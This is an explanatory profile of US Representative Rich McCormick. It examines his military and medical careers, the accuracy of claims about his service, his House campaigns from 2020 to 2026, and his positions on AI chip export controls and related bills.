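# Rich McCormick: Marine pilot, emergency physician and Georgia congressman

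## Military service and medical career

Rich McCormick is an emergency physician, retired military officer and Republican who represents Georgia's 7th congressional district in the US House of Representatives. He took office on 3 January 2023 and sits on the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees. He also chairs the House science committee's oversight subcommittee and once belonged to the House's task force on artificial intelligence, according to the profile *Rep. McCormick (R-GA)* by the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group.

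Most published information about McCormick's earlier life comes from McCormick himself, including nearly everything about his squadrons and deployments. The emergency physicians' magazine ACEP Now (2020) printed a sketch during his first campaign that matches the biography on his campaign website almost word for word, and later profiles repeat the same list of posts. Local newspapers reported on his hospital work in Georgia as it happened. Military press releases describe the Afghan hospital where he says he served, but they don't name him.

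### The Marine Corps, 1990–2006

The fullest chronology is an unsigned profile on the Georgia Aviation Hall of Fame website. It begins in 1987, when McCormick entered a Marine programme that trains college students as officers. He finished officer candidate training in 1989 as the honor graduate for physical fitness. In 1990 he earned a bachelor's degree at Oregon State University and became a Marine officer. His flight training lasted until 1993.

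He then flew the CH-53E Super Stallion, a heavy transport helicopter that carries troops, vehicles and artillery, often from ship to shore. According to the Hall of Fame profile, he flew it for more than 2,000 hours and held a senior squadron pilot's qualifications, which allowed him to command the aircraft, lead a formation, test helicopters after maintenance, and teach others to fly with night-vision goggles or very close to the ground.

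The profile's dates for McCormick's deployments don't match the operations it names. According to the profile, he sailed in 1994 with the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a self-contained force that lives aboard ships, for "Operation Restore Hope" in Rwanda, and in 1996 with the 13th for "Operation Vigilant Warrior". Restore Hope was the mission in Somalia in 1992 and 1993; the 1994 relief operation for Rwandan refugees was called Support Hope. Vigilant Warrior was the American build-up in the Persian Gulf after Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait in October 1994, two years before the second deployment. *Dr. Rich McCormick for Congress* (Mike, 2020), a biography posted with a business podcast, lists "North Africa", which fits neither Rwanda nor Somalia.

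Someone probably mixed up the names long afterwards. The profile also lists a Humanitarian Service Medal and two awards of the Armed Forces Expeditionary Medal for McCormick. These would fit a relief mission and one or two tense deployments, but the information comes from the same unsigned page. He plausibly went to Africa and the Gulf in the mid-1990s, but it is unclear which operations he joined.

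After the second deployment, he spent a tour on the ground with the 1st Air Naval Gunfire Liaison Company, whose officers accompany Army or allied units in the field and call in American aircraft and naval gunfire for them. McCormick did this for the US Army's 101st and 10th Mountain divisions and, on a deployment, for South Korean marines. He also qualified as a parachutist, and served in a CH-53 squadron again from 1999 to 2001. His Master of Business Administration, from National University in California, is dated 1999, so he must have earned it while on active duty.

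McCormick's last Marine post was in Atlanta, as Marine Officer Instructor for the Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps at Georgia Tech and Morehouse College. He taught students who would become Navy and Marine officers when they graduated. While he held the post, he took his pre-medical courses at Georgia Tech. He resigned from active duty as a major in 2006.

McCormick served in the Marines for 16 years but probably flew for about half of them. The rest included three years before he finished flight training, the tour with the liaison company and the teaching post. The podcast biography counts all 16 years as service "as a Helicopter Pilot". The Marines also used him for publicity in a recruiting commercial and as a competitor on the television show *American Gladiators*.

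### Medical school, Grady and the Navy, 2006–2017

After leaving the Marines, McCormick entered Morehouse School of Medicine, a historically Black medical school in Atlanta, and received his medical degree in 2010. His classmates elected him student body president. According to Mike's podcast page, this happened in his final year, "the same year President Obama was elected", but Obama won in November 2008 and McCormick's final year began in 2009. According to the same page, he joined the relief effort in Haiti after the 2010 "tsunami", which was actually an earthquake. These small errors suggest that nobody checked the page's details, but they don't make the presidency or the Haiti trip doubtful.

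After medical school, McCormick did a residency (supervised hospital training in a specialty) in emergency medicine through Emory University at Grady Hospital, Atlanta's large public hospital. None of the biographies gives dates for the residency, but LegiList's *Richard McCormick*, an entry in the style of Congress's own biographical directory, lists him in the Marine Corps from 1990 to 2006 and in the Navy from 2013 to 2017. That leaves three years between his medical degree and his Navy service, a normal length for an emergency medicine residency.

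McCormick worked as a Navy emergency physician at the naval hospital at Camp Lejeune, a large Marine base in North Carolina. According to his campaign's *Priorities* page, he headed a committee there on polypharmacy (patients taking several drugs at once) and wrote policy that cut the number of "concerning polysubstance abusers" by over 65% in one year. The page doesn't give the starting number or explain who counted as concerning, and the figure has no support outside the campaign.

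In 2016 McCormick went to Kandahar as head of emergency medicine at the NATO Role 3 hospital. Role 3 is NATO's term for a hospital in the war zone with specialist surgeons and intensive care, a level above the medics who travel with units and the small surgical teams near the fighting. In a caption for a photograph taken there, a Navy officer described the hospital as the main trauma centre for combat casualties in southern Afghanistan (Volk, 2015).

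Staff rotated about every six months. Berniard (2016), in *Change of Command at Kandahar ROLE III MMU*, reported that the team that took over in October 2015 cared for 2,710 patients and performed more than 90 operations on critically injured people before it left. The next team, of 83 sailors, arrived on 1 April 2016. Berniard (2016), in *NATO ROLE III MMU Oscar Rotation Celebrates Half Way Point*, recorded that it had trained since January, partly at a Los Angeles trauma centre, and had treated about 1,200 acute patients by its halfway point on 3 July. McCormick's biographies give only the year, so he could have belonged to either team, or to the one that followed in the autumn.

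The emergency department McCormick headed in Kandahar was probably small. *Perspectives of a Deployed Combat Hospital Commander* (2016), a set of slides on Health.mil about an earlier rotation, lists 87 staff, including three emergency physicians. A table that seems to cover the emergency department counts 422 patients from March to September, 23 of them with battle injuries. If McCormick's rotation was similar, he led two other emergency physicians, plus nurses and medics, and most of their patients had ordinary illnesses or accidental injuries. The job was still serious, because helicopters brought the badly wounded to Kandahar, and a department that small had to cope when several arrived at once.

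He retired from the Navy in 2017 as a commander, one pay grade above major, his rank in the Marines.

### How many years of service?

McCormick's own figure for the length of his military service varies a little. His campaign biography gives "over 20 years" in the Marine Corps and Navy, and the *Issues* page of his congressional office gives "over 20 years on active duty". In a 2023 hearing, he said it was over 21 years. Elsewhere the figure is over 25.

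McCormick served about 20 years according to the directory-style dates, 16 in the Marines and four in the Navy. Because those dates are whole years, the true total could be anything from about 18 to nearly 22, so "over 20" is fair and "over 21" is possible. "Over 25" is accurate only if it counts the whole span from 1990 to 2017, which is 27 years and includes the seven he spent in medical school and residency. An active-duty pension normally requires 20 years of service. McCormick left the Marines about four years short of that, and his Navy service made up the difference.

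National Journal's *Rich McCormick (GA-6)* (2022) says McCormick earned his medical degree "while serving in the Navy" and that his Marine deployments included Afghanistan. Neither claim fits the other accounts. He resigned from the Marines in 2006 to attend medical school, and the Hall of Fame profile places his Navy commission after his residency. His Afghanistan deployment was in 2016, a decade after he left the Marines. A Navy scholarship during medical school could explain the first mistake, since the services pay for some students' training in return for later duty, but none of his biographies mentions one. More likely, someone made both mistakes while condensing two careers into a few bullet points.

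*Meet the Emergency Physicians Running for Congress* (Dark, Schneid and Stanton, 2024) says McCormick earned both his business and medical degrees "between deployments". That is literally true, but the deployments before and after his medical degree were well over a decade apart, and he was a civilian for much of that time.

### Emergency rooms in Gwinnett County

McCormick went straight from the Navy into civilian practice in Gwinnett County, in the suburbs north-east of Atlanta. This period is better documented. Before the 2020 race, the local Forsyth County News identified him as an emergency physician at Gwinnett Medical Center in *Physician touts conservative credentials for District 7 race*. Other profiles list both Gwinnett Medical Center and Northside Hospital. Gwinnett Medical Center merged into the Northside system in 2019, so the two names may partly refer to the same emergency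 room.

An emergency physician sees whoever comes through the door, insured or not, and has to decide quickly who is in danger, stabilise them and pass them on to a ward, a surgeon or home. McCormick worked nights. He told a House hearing in 2024 that he had treated thousands of patients on night shifts from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to its end. The number is his own, but it is an ordinary one for a full-time emergency physician over that period. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Favored to win Georgia's 6th District, McCormick maps out his D.C. plan* (2022), he spoke of four patients who had died of overdoses that year alone. (The same article calls him a "Navy pilot"; he flew for the Marines, and the Navy employed him as a doctor.)

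The job also led him into politics. He told Dark (2022), in *Emergency Physicians Running for Congress in 2022*, that people at the state capitol asked him to run when he went there with the Medical Association of Georgia to lobby over surprise medical bills.

McCormick kept working shifts almost until he was sworn in. In early December 2022 he told Axios (2022) that he had eight shifts left at Northside Hospital Gwinnett before starting in Congress on 3 January. This is the best evidence for when he stopped regular hospital work. By October 2024 Dark and colleagues were describing the Northside job in the past tense.

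In July 2023, McCormick joined the volunteer professionals who treat uninsured patients at the Good Shepherd Clinic, a free clinic north of Atlanta, according to Dawson County News' *'True happiness comes from the service of others'*. He volunteered there while in Congress, according to the undated Hall of Fame profile as well. It is unclear how often he volunteers or whether he still does. In November 2026, his office's website still called him an "Emergency Room physician", which accurately describes his training but is out of date as a description of his job.

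### The claim about his medical licence

McCormick has told Congress at least twice that his views on COVID-19 nearly harmed his career. He first said so on 14 September 2023, in an opening statement recorded in the transcript of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Oh Doctor, Where Art Thou?* (2023). He said that in 2020 government officials who had never treated the virus censored his medical opinion, and that "some people even threatened to take away my license". He added that he was not against vaccines and had been among the first people in the country to get one.

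He repeated the claim on 3 June 2024, when the same subcommittee questioned Anthony Fauci, the former head of the federal infectious-disease institute. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, McCormick said the threat came from a disagreement with "bureaucrats" and added a new detail, that he was "literally taken off the internet".

Neither statement identifies the person who made the threat, the website, or the opinion that prompted it. McCormick also told Fauci that he himself had turned out to be right about everything he was censored on, which cannot be checked without knowing what he had said. Fauci never responded to the licence claim because McCormick didn't ask him about it. McCormick asked instead whether Fauci had treated COVID-19 patients, then moved on to vaccine mandates. In an earlier television interview, which his office posted as *Congressman McCormick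 on Covid Censorship* (2023), McCormick complained that "a lot of people were silenced" for disagreeing with Fauci or the Biden administration. The posted text doesn't mention his own licence, and Biden did not take office until January 2021.

The identity of "some people" matters because only Georgia's medical board can revoke a Georgia medical licence; federal officials can't. But a PolitiFact article on doctors and COVID-19 misinformation explained that anyone may complain to a state board, so a stranger could have made the threat as easily as an official. Boards did occasionally act. In December 2020, Oregon's board suspended a doctor who refused to wear a mask in his clinic and told patients that masks didn't work. But PolitiFact identified only two doctors who had reportedly faced such sanctions, and the medical ethicist Arthur Caplan told its reporters that the boards were slow, weak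 and busy with worse offences.

It is plausible that somebody threatened to report McCormick, but much less plausible that the federal government threatened his livelihood, as the 2024 version implies. No board document, letter or second witness has surfaced to support either version, and the threat remains McCormick's claim. He continued to practise medicine. ACEP Now listed him as working at both Gwinnett hospitals in October 2020, and he was still on the rota there two years later.

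## House campaigns from 2020 to 2026

McCormick traces his political career to an argument about surprise medical bills, which come from doctors outside a patient's insurance network, often ones the patient never chose, such as the emergency physician on duty. He told Dark that he "actually got mad at my own party" while lobbying with the Medical Association of Georgia, because some Republicans at the state capitol were blocking legislation that both doctors and patient groups supported. People first asked him to run for the state Senate, and the idea "very quickly escalated" to Congress.

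This is McCormick's own account, given to a magazine for emergency physicians. Those physicians had money at stake as well as their patients' interests, since laws on surprise bills affect what an out-of-network doctor can collect. But the account fits his 2020 campaign website, which listed an end to surprise billing among its four health care pledges.

The table lists his contested elections. The figures up to 2024 come from the *Rich McCormick* page on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

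| Year | Contest | McCormick | Nearest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7th District, Republican primary | 35,280 (55.1%) | Renee Unterman, 11,143 (17.4%) |
| 2020 | 7th District, general election | 180,564 (48.6%) | Carolyn Bourdeaux (Democrat), 190,900 (51.4%) |
| 2022 | 6th District, Republican primary | 48,967 (43.1%) | Jake Evans, 26,160 (23.0%) |
| 2022 | 6th District, primary runoff | 27,455 (66.5%) | Jake Evans, 13,808 (33.5%) |
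| 2022 | 6th District, general election | 206,886 (62.2%) | Bob Christian (Democrat), 125,612 (37.8%) |
| 2024 | New 7th District, general election | 275,907 (64.9%) | Bob Christian (Democrat), 149,535 (35.1%) |
| 2026 | New 7th District, general election | 191,625 (56.2%) | Tony Kozycki (Democrat), 149,457 (43.8%) |

### 2020: a narrow defeat

In 2020 the 7th District covered most of Gwinnett County, where McCormick worked, and part of Forsyth County. Republicans had held the seat since 1995, but the area was becoming more diverse and more Democratic. In 2018 the Republican incumbent, Rob Woodall, beat Carolyn Bourdeaux by just over 400 votes, the closest House race in the country. Woodall then retired.

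McCormick won the seven-candidate Republican primary on 9 June 2020 with 55.1% of the vote, more than three times the runner-up's share. His majority spared him the runoff that Georgia otherwise holds between the top two candidates. In November he lost to Bourdeaux by 10,336 votes, or 2.8 percentage points. That is his only defeat in a House race and the only time he has run in a closely divided district.

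### 2022: a safer seat and a Trump-backed rival

States redraw their congressional districts after the census every ten years. Georgia's Republican-led legislature drew a new 6th District that made a Republican win "all but certain", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The 6th's Democratic incumbent, Lucy McBath, moved to the neighbouring 7th and beat Bourdeaux in the primary there. McCormick had signed up for a rematch against Bourdeaux in the 7th, but switched to the 6th.

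McCormick probably would not have reached Congress without the move. Mark Gonsalves, who had finished third behind him in the 2020 primary, became the Republican candidate in the new 7th and won only 39% against McBath. McCormick might have done better, but he would have needed 11 points more than Gonsalves to win.

The Republican nominee was almost certain to win the general election, so the primary was the main contest. McCormick led a field of nine with 43.1% and went into a runoff with Jake Evans, a lawyer. Donald Trump endorsed Evans, although McCormick and the other candidates also professed loyalty to Trump, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The runoff therefore tested the influence of Trump's endorsement more than voters' opinion of him.

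McCormick won the runoff by two to one. Turnout fell from 113,553 votes in May to 41,263 in June. McCormick received 56% as many votes as he had in May, and Evans received 53% as many. So McCormick won mainly because he had started with nearly twice as many supporters. More than 38,000 people had voted for the other seven candidates in May, and Trump's endorsement doesn't seem to have brought many of them to Evans.

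The campaign was also McCormick's most expensive. He raised about $4.6 million for the 2022 election, compared with $2.7 million in 2020 and $2.3 million in 2024. In November 2022 he beat Bob Christian, a Democrat, by more than 81,000 votes.

### 2024: a new number for much the same area

The new map was used for only one election. A federal court ordered Georgia to create another majority-Black district, and Republican legislators did so while protecting their party's advantage in House seats, according to the Associated Press' *AP Race Call*. McCormick and McBath then swapped districts, with McCormick running in the 7th and McBath in the 6th.

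McCormick's old 6th District had included all of Forsyth and Dawson counties, northern Fulton County, part of Cherokee County and eastern Cobb County. The new 7th dropped Cobb, kept much of the rest, and added Lumpkin County and western Hall County. It was also a safe Republican seat. If the new lines had existed in 2020, Trump would have beaten Joe Biden there by 59.0% to 39.5%, according to Ballotpedia's *Georgia's 7th Congressional District election, 2024*.

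No Republican opposed McCormick in the primary, and he beat Christian again in November, by 275,907 votes to 149,535. (A figure of 178,208 for Christian also appears online. It can't be right, because the two candidates' votes would then add up to more than the 425,442 cast in the race.)

### The doctor and the Marine as campaign material

McCormick put health care first on his 2020 website. He argued that an emergency physician who treats patients regardless of insurance understands what care costs, and that "it's time to send a physician to DC". He promised to end surprise bills, protect people with pre-existing conditions, cut doctors' federal paperwork and oppose a government-run insurance system. He cited his military service in support of his promises on defence and veterans' care. In October 2020 his campaign released advertisements called "The Marine" and "Morehouse", the name of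 his medical school.

By 2022 health care had dropped to sixth place on McCormick's website, and the section was mostly about the pandemic. He now wanted to end mask mandates "Everywhere!" and leave vaccination to individual choice, and he called himself a "100% pro-life doctor". His pledges on surprise medical bills and pre-existing conditions were gone. Congress had banned most surprise bills in December 2020, but that doesn't explain why he dropped the pledge on pre-existing conditions. He probably made these changes because he now had to win over Republican primary voters instead of a divided suburb.

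McCormick also used his military record to support positions that don't depend on anything he learned as a pilot or Navy doctor. His 2022 website cited his oath as an officer in support of gun rights and described Democratic proposals on voting as "not the America Rich McCormick fought for". The 2024 website reused the text, including a line that he was "in his third year" of treating COVID-19 in the emergency room, although he had been in Congress for over a year by then.

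McCormick made a more practical case when Dark (2022) asked why he was suited to Congress. He said the military and health care were the government's two biggest items of spending, and he had worked in both. (Social Security costs more than the military, but both are large.) In the same interview he wrongly called his 2022 race one of the most hotly contested in America, but correctly said it was almost certain to send a doctor to Congress.

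While running in the 7th District, McCormick, an emergency physician, told the Gwinnett County school board that careless children could turn a mask into a "disease-spreading organism". He could offer no evidence for this, according to a caption in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Rich McCormick wins election in Georgia’s 6th Congressional District* (2022).

### 2026: a smaller majority

In February 2025, less than two months into McCormick's second term, a crowd jeered him at a town hall in Roswell over his support for the Trump administration. Much of the anger was about Elon Musk's cuts to the federal government. Dupree (2026) wrote in *U.S. House District 7* that the outrage "didn't translate into a primary challenge". One Republican, Eric Barfield, entered the race but withdrew, and Trump endorsed McCormick this time.

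Four Democrats competed to face McCormick. Tony Kozycki, an immigration lawyer from Alpharetta who lent his campaign more than $300,000, won after a runoff in June. Like McCormick, Kozycki had served in the military. He graduated from the US Naval Academy and flew three combat deployments in F/A-18 jets as a naval flight officer, who operates an aircraft's systems but doesn't pilot it. He told CBS News that he decided to run after learning about Godfrey Wade, an Army veteran from Georgia whom the government deported to Jamaica after an arrest for driving without a licence.

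Kozycki campaigned against McCormick partly on Trump's immigration policy and partly on McCormick's absence. He told WDUN (2026), a local radio station, that the district was "very hungry for some new leadership", with roots among its residents. Bluestein (2026) reported in *A long-shot Democrat is gaining attention* that Kozycki spent much of the autumn debating an empty podium because McCormick ignored him. Georgia's Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, told supporters in Roswell to take Kozycki seriously.

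McCormick's spokesman, Ryan Mahoney, replied that the congressman wasn't "wasting his time playing these stupid political games" and accused Kozycki of "failed socialist policies". The label poorly described at least part of Kozycki's platform, since Kozycki wanted more money for border enforcement and said the Biden administration had made a major mistake at the border.

An October poll by a Democratic firm put Kozycki ahead by 47% to 45%, but McCormick won on 3 November by 12 points, down from almost 30 points in 2024. WSB Radio's *Georgia House races bring familiar faces and new winners to Congress* (2026) reported the next day that he was one of several Georgia incumbents to win re-election.

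Kozycki received 149,457 votes, 78 fewer than Christian had in 2024, although turnout is normally much lower when there is no presidential race. McCormick received 84,282 fewer than he had in 2024. Some of his 2024 voters must have stayed home, and others may have switched to Kozycki, offsetting the loss of Christian voters who stayed home. The vote totals don't show how many switched.

### Did McCormick become more popular?

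McCormick's share of the vote rose from 48.6% to 62.2% and then 64.9% in his first three general elections. Each election used different district boundaries, so the increase is not clear evidence that his personal support grew. A Republican's share rises when legislators replace Democratic neighbourhoods with Republican ones, even if no voter changes their mind.

In 2024, McCormick won 52% of the vote in the Fulton County part of the district, which cast 43% of the district's votes. He beat Christian there by 95,223 to 87,919, according to Fulton County's *Election Summary Report Official Complete November 5 2024 V2* (2024). Subtracting those votes from the district total gives him about 75% everywhere else. A mapmaker could therefore have given McCormick a close race or a landslide by choosing which of these voters to include.

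McCormick's share of the vote fell by 8.7 points between 2024 and 2026, the only two elections he has fought on the same district lines. Republican House candidates' combined share across Georgia fell by almost exactly the same amount, in a year when Democrats won the races for governor and US senator. His decline therefore isn't good evidence that he became personally unpopular.

A better test is to compare McCormick with other Republicans on the same ballot in the same district. In 2024 he ran four or five points ahead of Trump, who won about 60% there. In 2026 he ran about five points ahead of the Republican candidate for the US Senate, Mike Collins, but about three points behind the candidate for governor, Rick Jackson. McCormick may therefore have some appeal beyond his party's usual vote, though the candidates faced different opponents, and Collins's opponent, Ossoff, won 59% of the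 vote statewide. The clearest sign of McCormick's personal support is still the 2022 primary and runoff, because every candidate was a Republican and party loyalty couldn't decide the result.

### A Senate run in 2028

In July 2025 McCormick ruled out running for the Senate seat that Ossoff defended in 2026. Georgia's next Senate race is for Raphael Warnock's seat in 2028. When an interviewer asked about that race in November 2026, McCormick said he "would literally be unpatriotic to not consider" running. The description of the Just the News video *Rep. Rich McCormick eyes 2028 GA Senate run* includes this quotation and adds that he pointed to his "standout electoral track record in Georgia".

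He was already preparing before the midterm. In October, Bluestein reported that McCormick had travelled to South Georgia, far outside his district, to meet Republican activists and local officials, and was working to improve his relationship with Trump and Trump's allies. McCormick had beaten Trump's candidate in 2022 and had first backed Ron DeSantis for the 2024 presidential nomination, endorsing Trump only after the New Hampshire primary.

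The electoral record he cites would help him more in a Republican primary than against Warnock. He won both his contested primaries by wide margins, the first outright and the second in a runoff, and has had no opponent on the primary ballot since.

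## Committee posts, bills and votes on AI

McCormick's three House committees deal with AI in different ways. Armed Services writes the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets US defence policy and authorizes defence spending. The bill can set rules for how the military buys, tests and uses AI. Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, members also try to attach bills to it that might not pass alone.

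The Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, including advanced AI chips. Most of McCormick's record on AI comes from this committee.

The House Science, Space and Technology Committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and the National Science Foundation, which funds research. In June 2026 the committee approved ten AI bills, each with at most one vote against, according to the committee. The bills would mostly support research, education and voluntary standards. McCormick chairs the committee's Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee, which can call witnesses and question agencies but doesn't normally write legislation.

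### The House AI Task Force

In February 2024 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force on AI and appointed twelve members each. McCormick was one of the twelve Republicans, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries. The task force published its report that December.

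Published summaries differ on how many recommendations the report contains. The law firm Steptoe counted 85, and Perleoni, in *Bipartisan House Working Group Releases AI Report*, counted 89. Both counted 66 findings, so they may have counted recommendations with several parts differently.

The task force wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields and Congress to legislate in small steps. It recommended closer oversight of the military's AI work and autonomous weapons, better tracking of AI's electricity use, and standards for who is liable when medical AI goes wrong. It found little evidence for restricting open AI models. Its 24 members issued these findings jointly, and nothing shows which conclusions McCormick shaped.

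The task force saw benefits and drawbacks to having federal law override state AI laws, and recommended a study of existing rules without taking a side. McCormick supported a 2025 House Republican provision that would have barred states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate removed it from that year's tax and spending bill. When someone at a conference in July asked whether he would keep pushing for it, he answered "100%", according to Route Fifty's *Congress’ AI moratorium isn’t dead yet, Rep. McCormick says* (2025).

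McCormick argued that a company facing 50 sets of state rules would need a whole department to follow them. Critics replied that the ban on state rules would stop states from dealing with harms caused by AI, and 17 Republican governors wrote to oppose it. McCormick's argument is a better case for a single national standard than for the provision he was defending, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

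### The AI diffusion rule

McCormick's first notable position on chips was restrictive. The Commerce Department had stopped exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but Chinese users could still rent them over the internet. In July 2023 McCormick co-sponsored the CLOUD AI Act, a bipartisan bill to close that gap. "We cannot allow communist China to endanger America's future" by abusing American technology, he said in a release from his office (Office of Rep. Rich McCormick, 2023).

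The Biden administration went much further in its last days in office with its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced US chips. A few close allies could buy them with little restriction, adversaries such as China could buy almost none, and countries in between faced caps. One aim was to stop buyers in other countries from passing chips on to China.

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before companies had to comply, McCormick and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who had also served on the task force, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked him to withdraw the rule or change its basic structure. They objected mainly to the rule's middle tier (Office of Rep. Rich McCormick, 2025), which covered more than 150 countries, including some NATO allies and European Union members.

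McCormick and Franklin argued that if these countries couldn't get American chips, China would fill the gap, as it had with 5G telephone networks. They also argued that American chipmakers would lose the revenue that pays for their next generation of products. Both congressmen wanted to keep chips from China but thought the rule was too broad.

The administration announced on 7 May that it planned to rescind the rule. Five days later McCormick wrote in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *Don't let AI slip away* (2025), that he had "led the charge" to change it. He also described a recent conversation with Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. McCormick called export controls "an essential tool" but wanted them to be precise and flexible.

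He probably overstated his part. Republican senators, including Roger Wicker and Pete Ricketts, had asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule about three weeks before McCormick did, according to *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (Office of Sen. Roger Wicker, 2025). The semiconductor industry had also opposed it. McCormick's letter came a week before the announcement, so it may have helped, but Lutnick was already under pressure from people with more power over the decision.

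McCormick didn't explain in the letter or the op-ed what a more "targeted" rule would contain, such as which chips it would cover or how it would catch smugglers. Months after dropping the Biden-era rule, the administration had no replacement and was considering whether to give up on writing one, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*.

### Sanctions for stealing technology

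McCormick's own bill on the subject, H.R. 1486, the Economic Espionage Prevention Act, would let the president block the property and visas of foreign companies that steal American trade secrets, break US export controls or support Russia's military. It targets companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to WorldECR's *House passes bill to sanction foreign companies engaged in economic espionage* (2025). The bill would also require a report on China's support for Russia's arms industry.

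The House passed the bill by voice vote on 5 May 2025 and sent it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs, brought it up under suspension of the rules (Congressional Record, *Economic Espionage Prevention Act*, 2025). House leaders mostly use that shortened procedure for bills they expect to pass easily.

H.R. 1486 is relevant to AI because chips and AI software are among the things foreign companies might steal or smuggle. But it wouldn't change which chips American companies may sell, and the president could decide not to use the sanctions.

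### The vote against the AI Overwatch Act

By the end of 2025 the argument was about selling chips to China itself rather than to the rest of the world. In April the Trump administration had banned exports to China of Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to fall just below the earlier limits. A few months later the administration reversed the ban, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with 25% of the money going to the US government.

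Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, H.R. 6875, that month. Under the bill, as described in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice before licensing chips such as the H200 for China, Russia or another "country of concern". Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution. Commerce would have to refuse licences for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, for at least two years. The bill would also cancel existing licences for these countries and freeze new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China.

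The bill would give Congress only limited power to block H200 sales. The president could veto a resolution blocking a sale, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The bill copies the system for reviewing arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions since the 1970s without ultimately stopping a sale. The ban on Blackwell chips and the cancelled licences would have a more direct effect.

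The Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026 to send the bill to the full House. McCormick and Andy Barr of Kentucky voted no, and Darrell Issa of California voted "present". Neither McCormick nor Barr explained his vote at the committee meeting, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, and no later explanation from McCormick has been found.

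The closest thing to a reason is a complaint McCormick made two and a half months earlier, reported in the Hudson Institute's *Congressman Rich McCormick on Securing American AI Leadership* (2025), that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was "doing basically the Diffusion Act 2.0". He probably meant the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Banks later also backed a Senate version of the Overwatch Act, so McCormick may have seen the two bills as parts of the same mistake. But he made the remark before Mast introduced the Overwatch Act.

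McCormick's objections to the diffusion rule don't easily apply to the Overwatch Act. He had complained that the rule would shut American companies out of friendly markets, but the act would restrict only sales to adversaries. It would also exempt approved American cloud companies from some licensing requirements when they install chips abroad.

Another possible reason is that McCormick agreed with Issa, who told the committee that Congress "is not a good regulator" and worried that reviews would delay production. Or he may have wanted to avoid a fight with the White House, whose AI adviser, David Sacks, said the bill would tie Trump's hands. Conservative influencers also attacked the bill online. McCormick's public statements don't make his reasons clear.

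In July 2026 Senate leaders were preparing to put the bill into their version of the NDAA, with the Blackwell ban cut to 18 months, according to a news item on the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) page. If it stays in, McCormick could face the question again when he votes on the whole defence bill, which is much harder to oppose.

### Settling disputes over export licences

Two months after voting against the Overwatch Act, McCormick introduced H.R. 7962, the Export Dispute Resolution Act, which deals with disagreements between federal departments over whether to grant an export licence. The bill might make some chip sales to China harder.

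A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy hears these disputes, and Commerce appoints its chair. Current law allows the committee to decide cases about a few listed technologies by majority vote. The U.S. House's *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026) would require a majority vote in those cases and in all cases about Russia and countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, which include China. If no option won a majority, the chair would decide.

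Under McCormick's bill, if Commerce supported a sale of AI chips to a Chinese buyer and the other three departments opposed it, the three would win the vote. If only Defense and State objected, the committee would split two to two, and the chair chosen by Commerce would break the tie. The bill would therefore give the security departments more power only when all three agreed.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026. The result is weak evidence that members were especially enthusiastic about it, because ten of the 22 bills at the same markup passed with no votes against, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Members split over other measures, including a bill to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, which passed by 36 to 8.

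In June McCormick offered almost the same text in the U.S. House of Representatives as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The print is apparently the House's defence bill for fiscal 2027. Neither version of the text mentions AI, though both would cover AI chips. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment, or whether McCormick sponsored other AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 or 2027 bills.

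### Are these positions consistent?

The case for tighter controls starts with China's shortage of chips. Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips for the country's AI companies, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls this the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States in AI. The administration's January 2026 rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200, about twice as many as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, according to Khawam.

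The rule requires exporters to certify that their customers will keep the chips from China's military. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, doubt that anyone could verify this once the chips are in China. Mast made the same case in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), calling likely buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies".

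Supporters of wider sales, including Sacks, think it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than Chinese ones. They argue that sales bring in money for American research and keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, while bans send customers to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. They also point out that the H200 isn't Nvidia's best chip.

This case is strongest for the 150 or so countries in the diffusion rule's middle tier, whose companies can choose between American and Chinese suppliers. It is weaker for China because Beijing can limit its companies' dependence at any time, and has already told them not to buy the H20 and to pause orders for the H200. Some analysts think this was only a bargaining tactic, but Wei Shaojun, a Chinese industry official, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

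McCormick's stated position lies between these camps. He wants to sell ordinary chips widely and keep the best technology from adversaries. That explains his opposition to the diffusion rule and his support for the CLOUD AI Act and H.R. 1486, but not his vote against the Overwatch Act, whose firmest provision would keep the most advanced chips from China.

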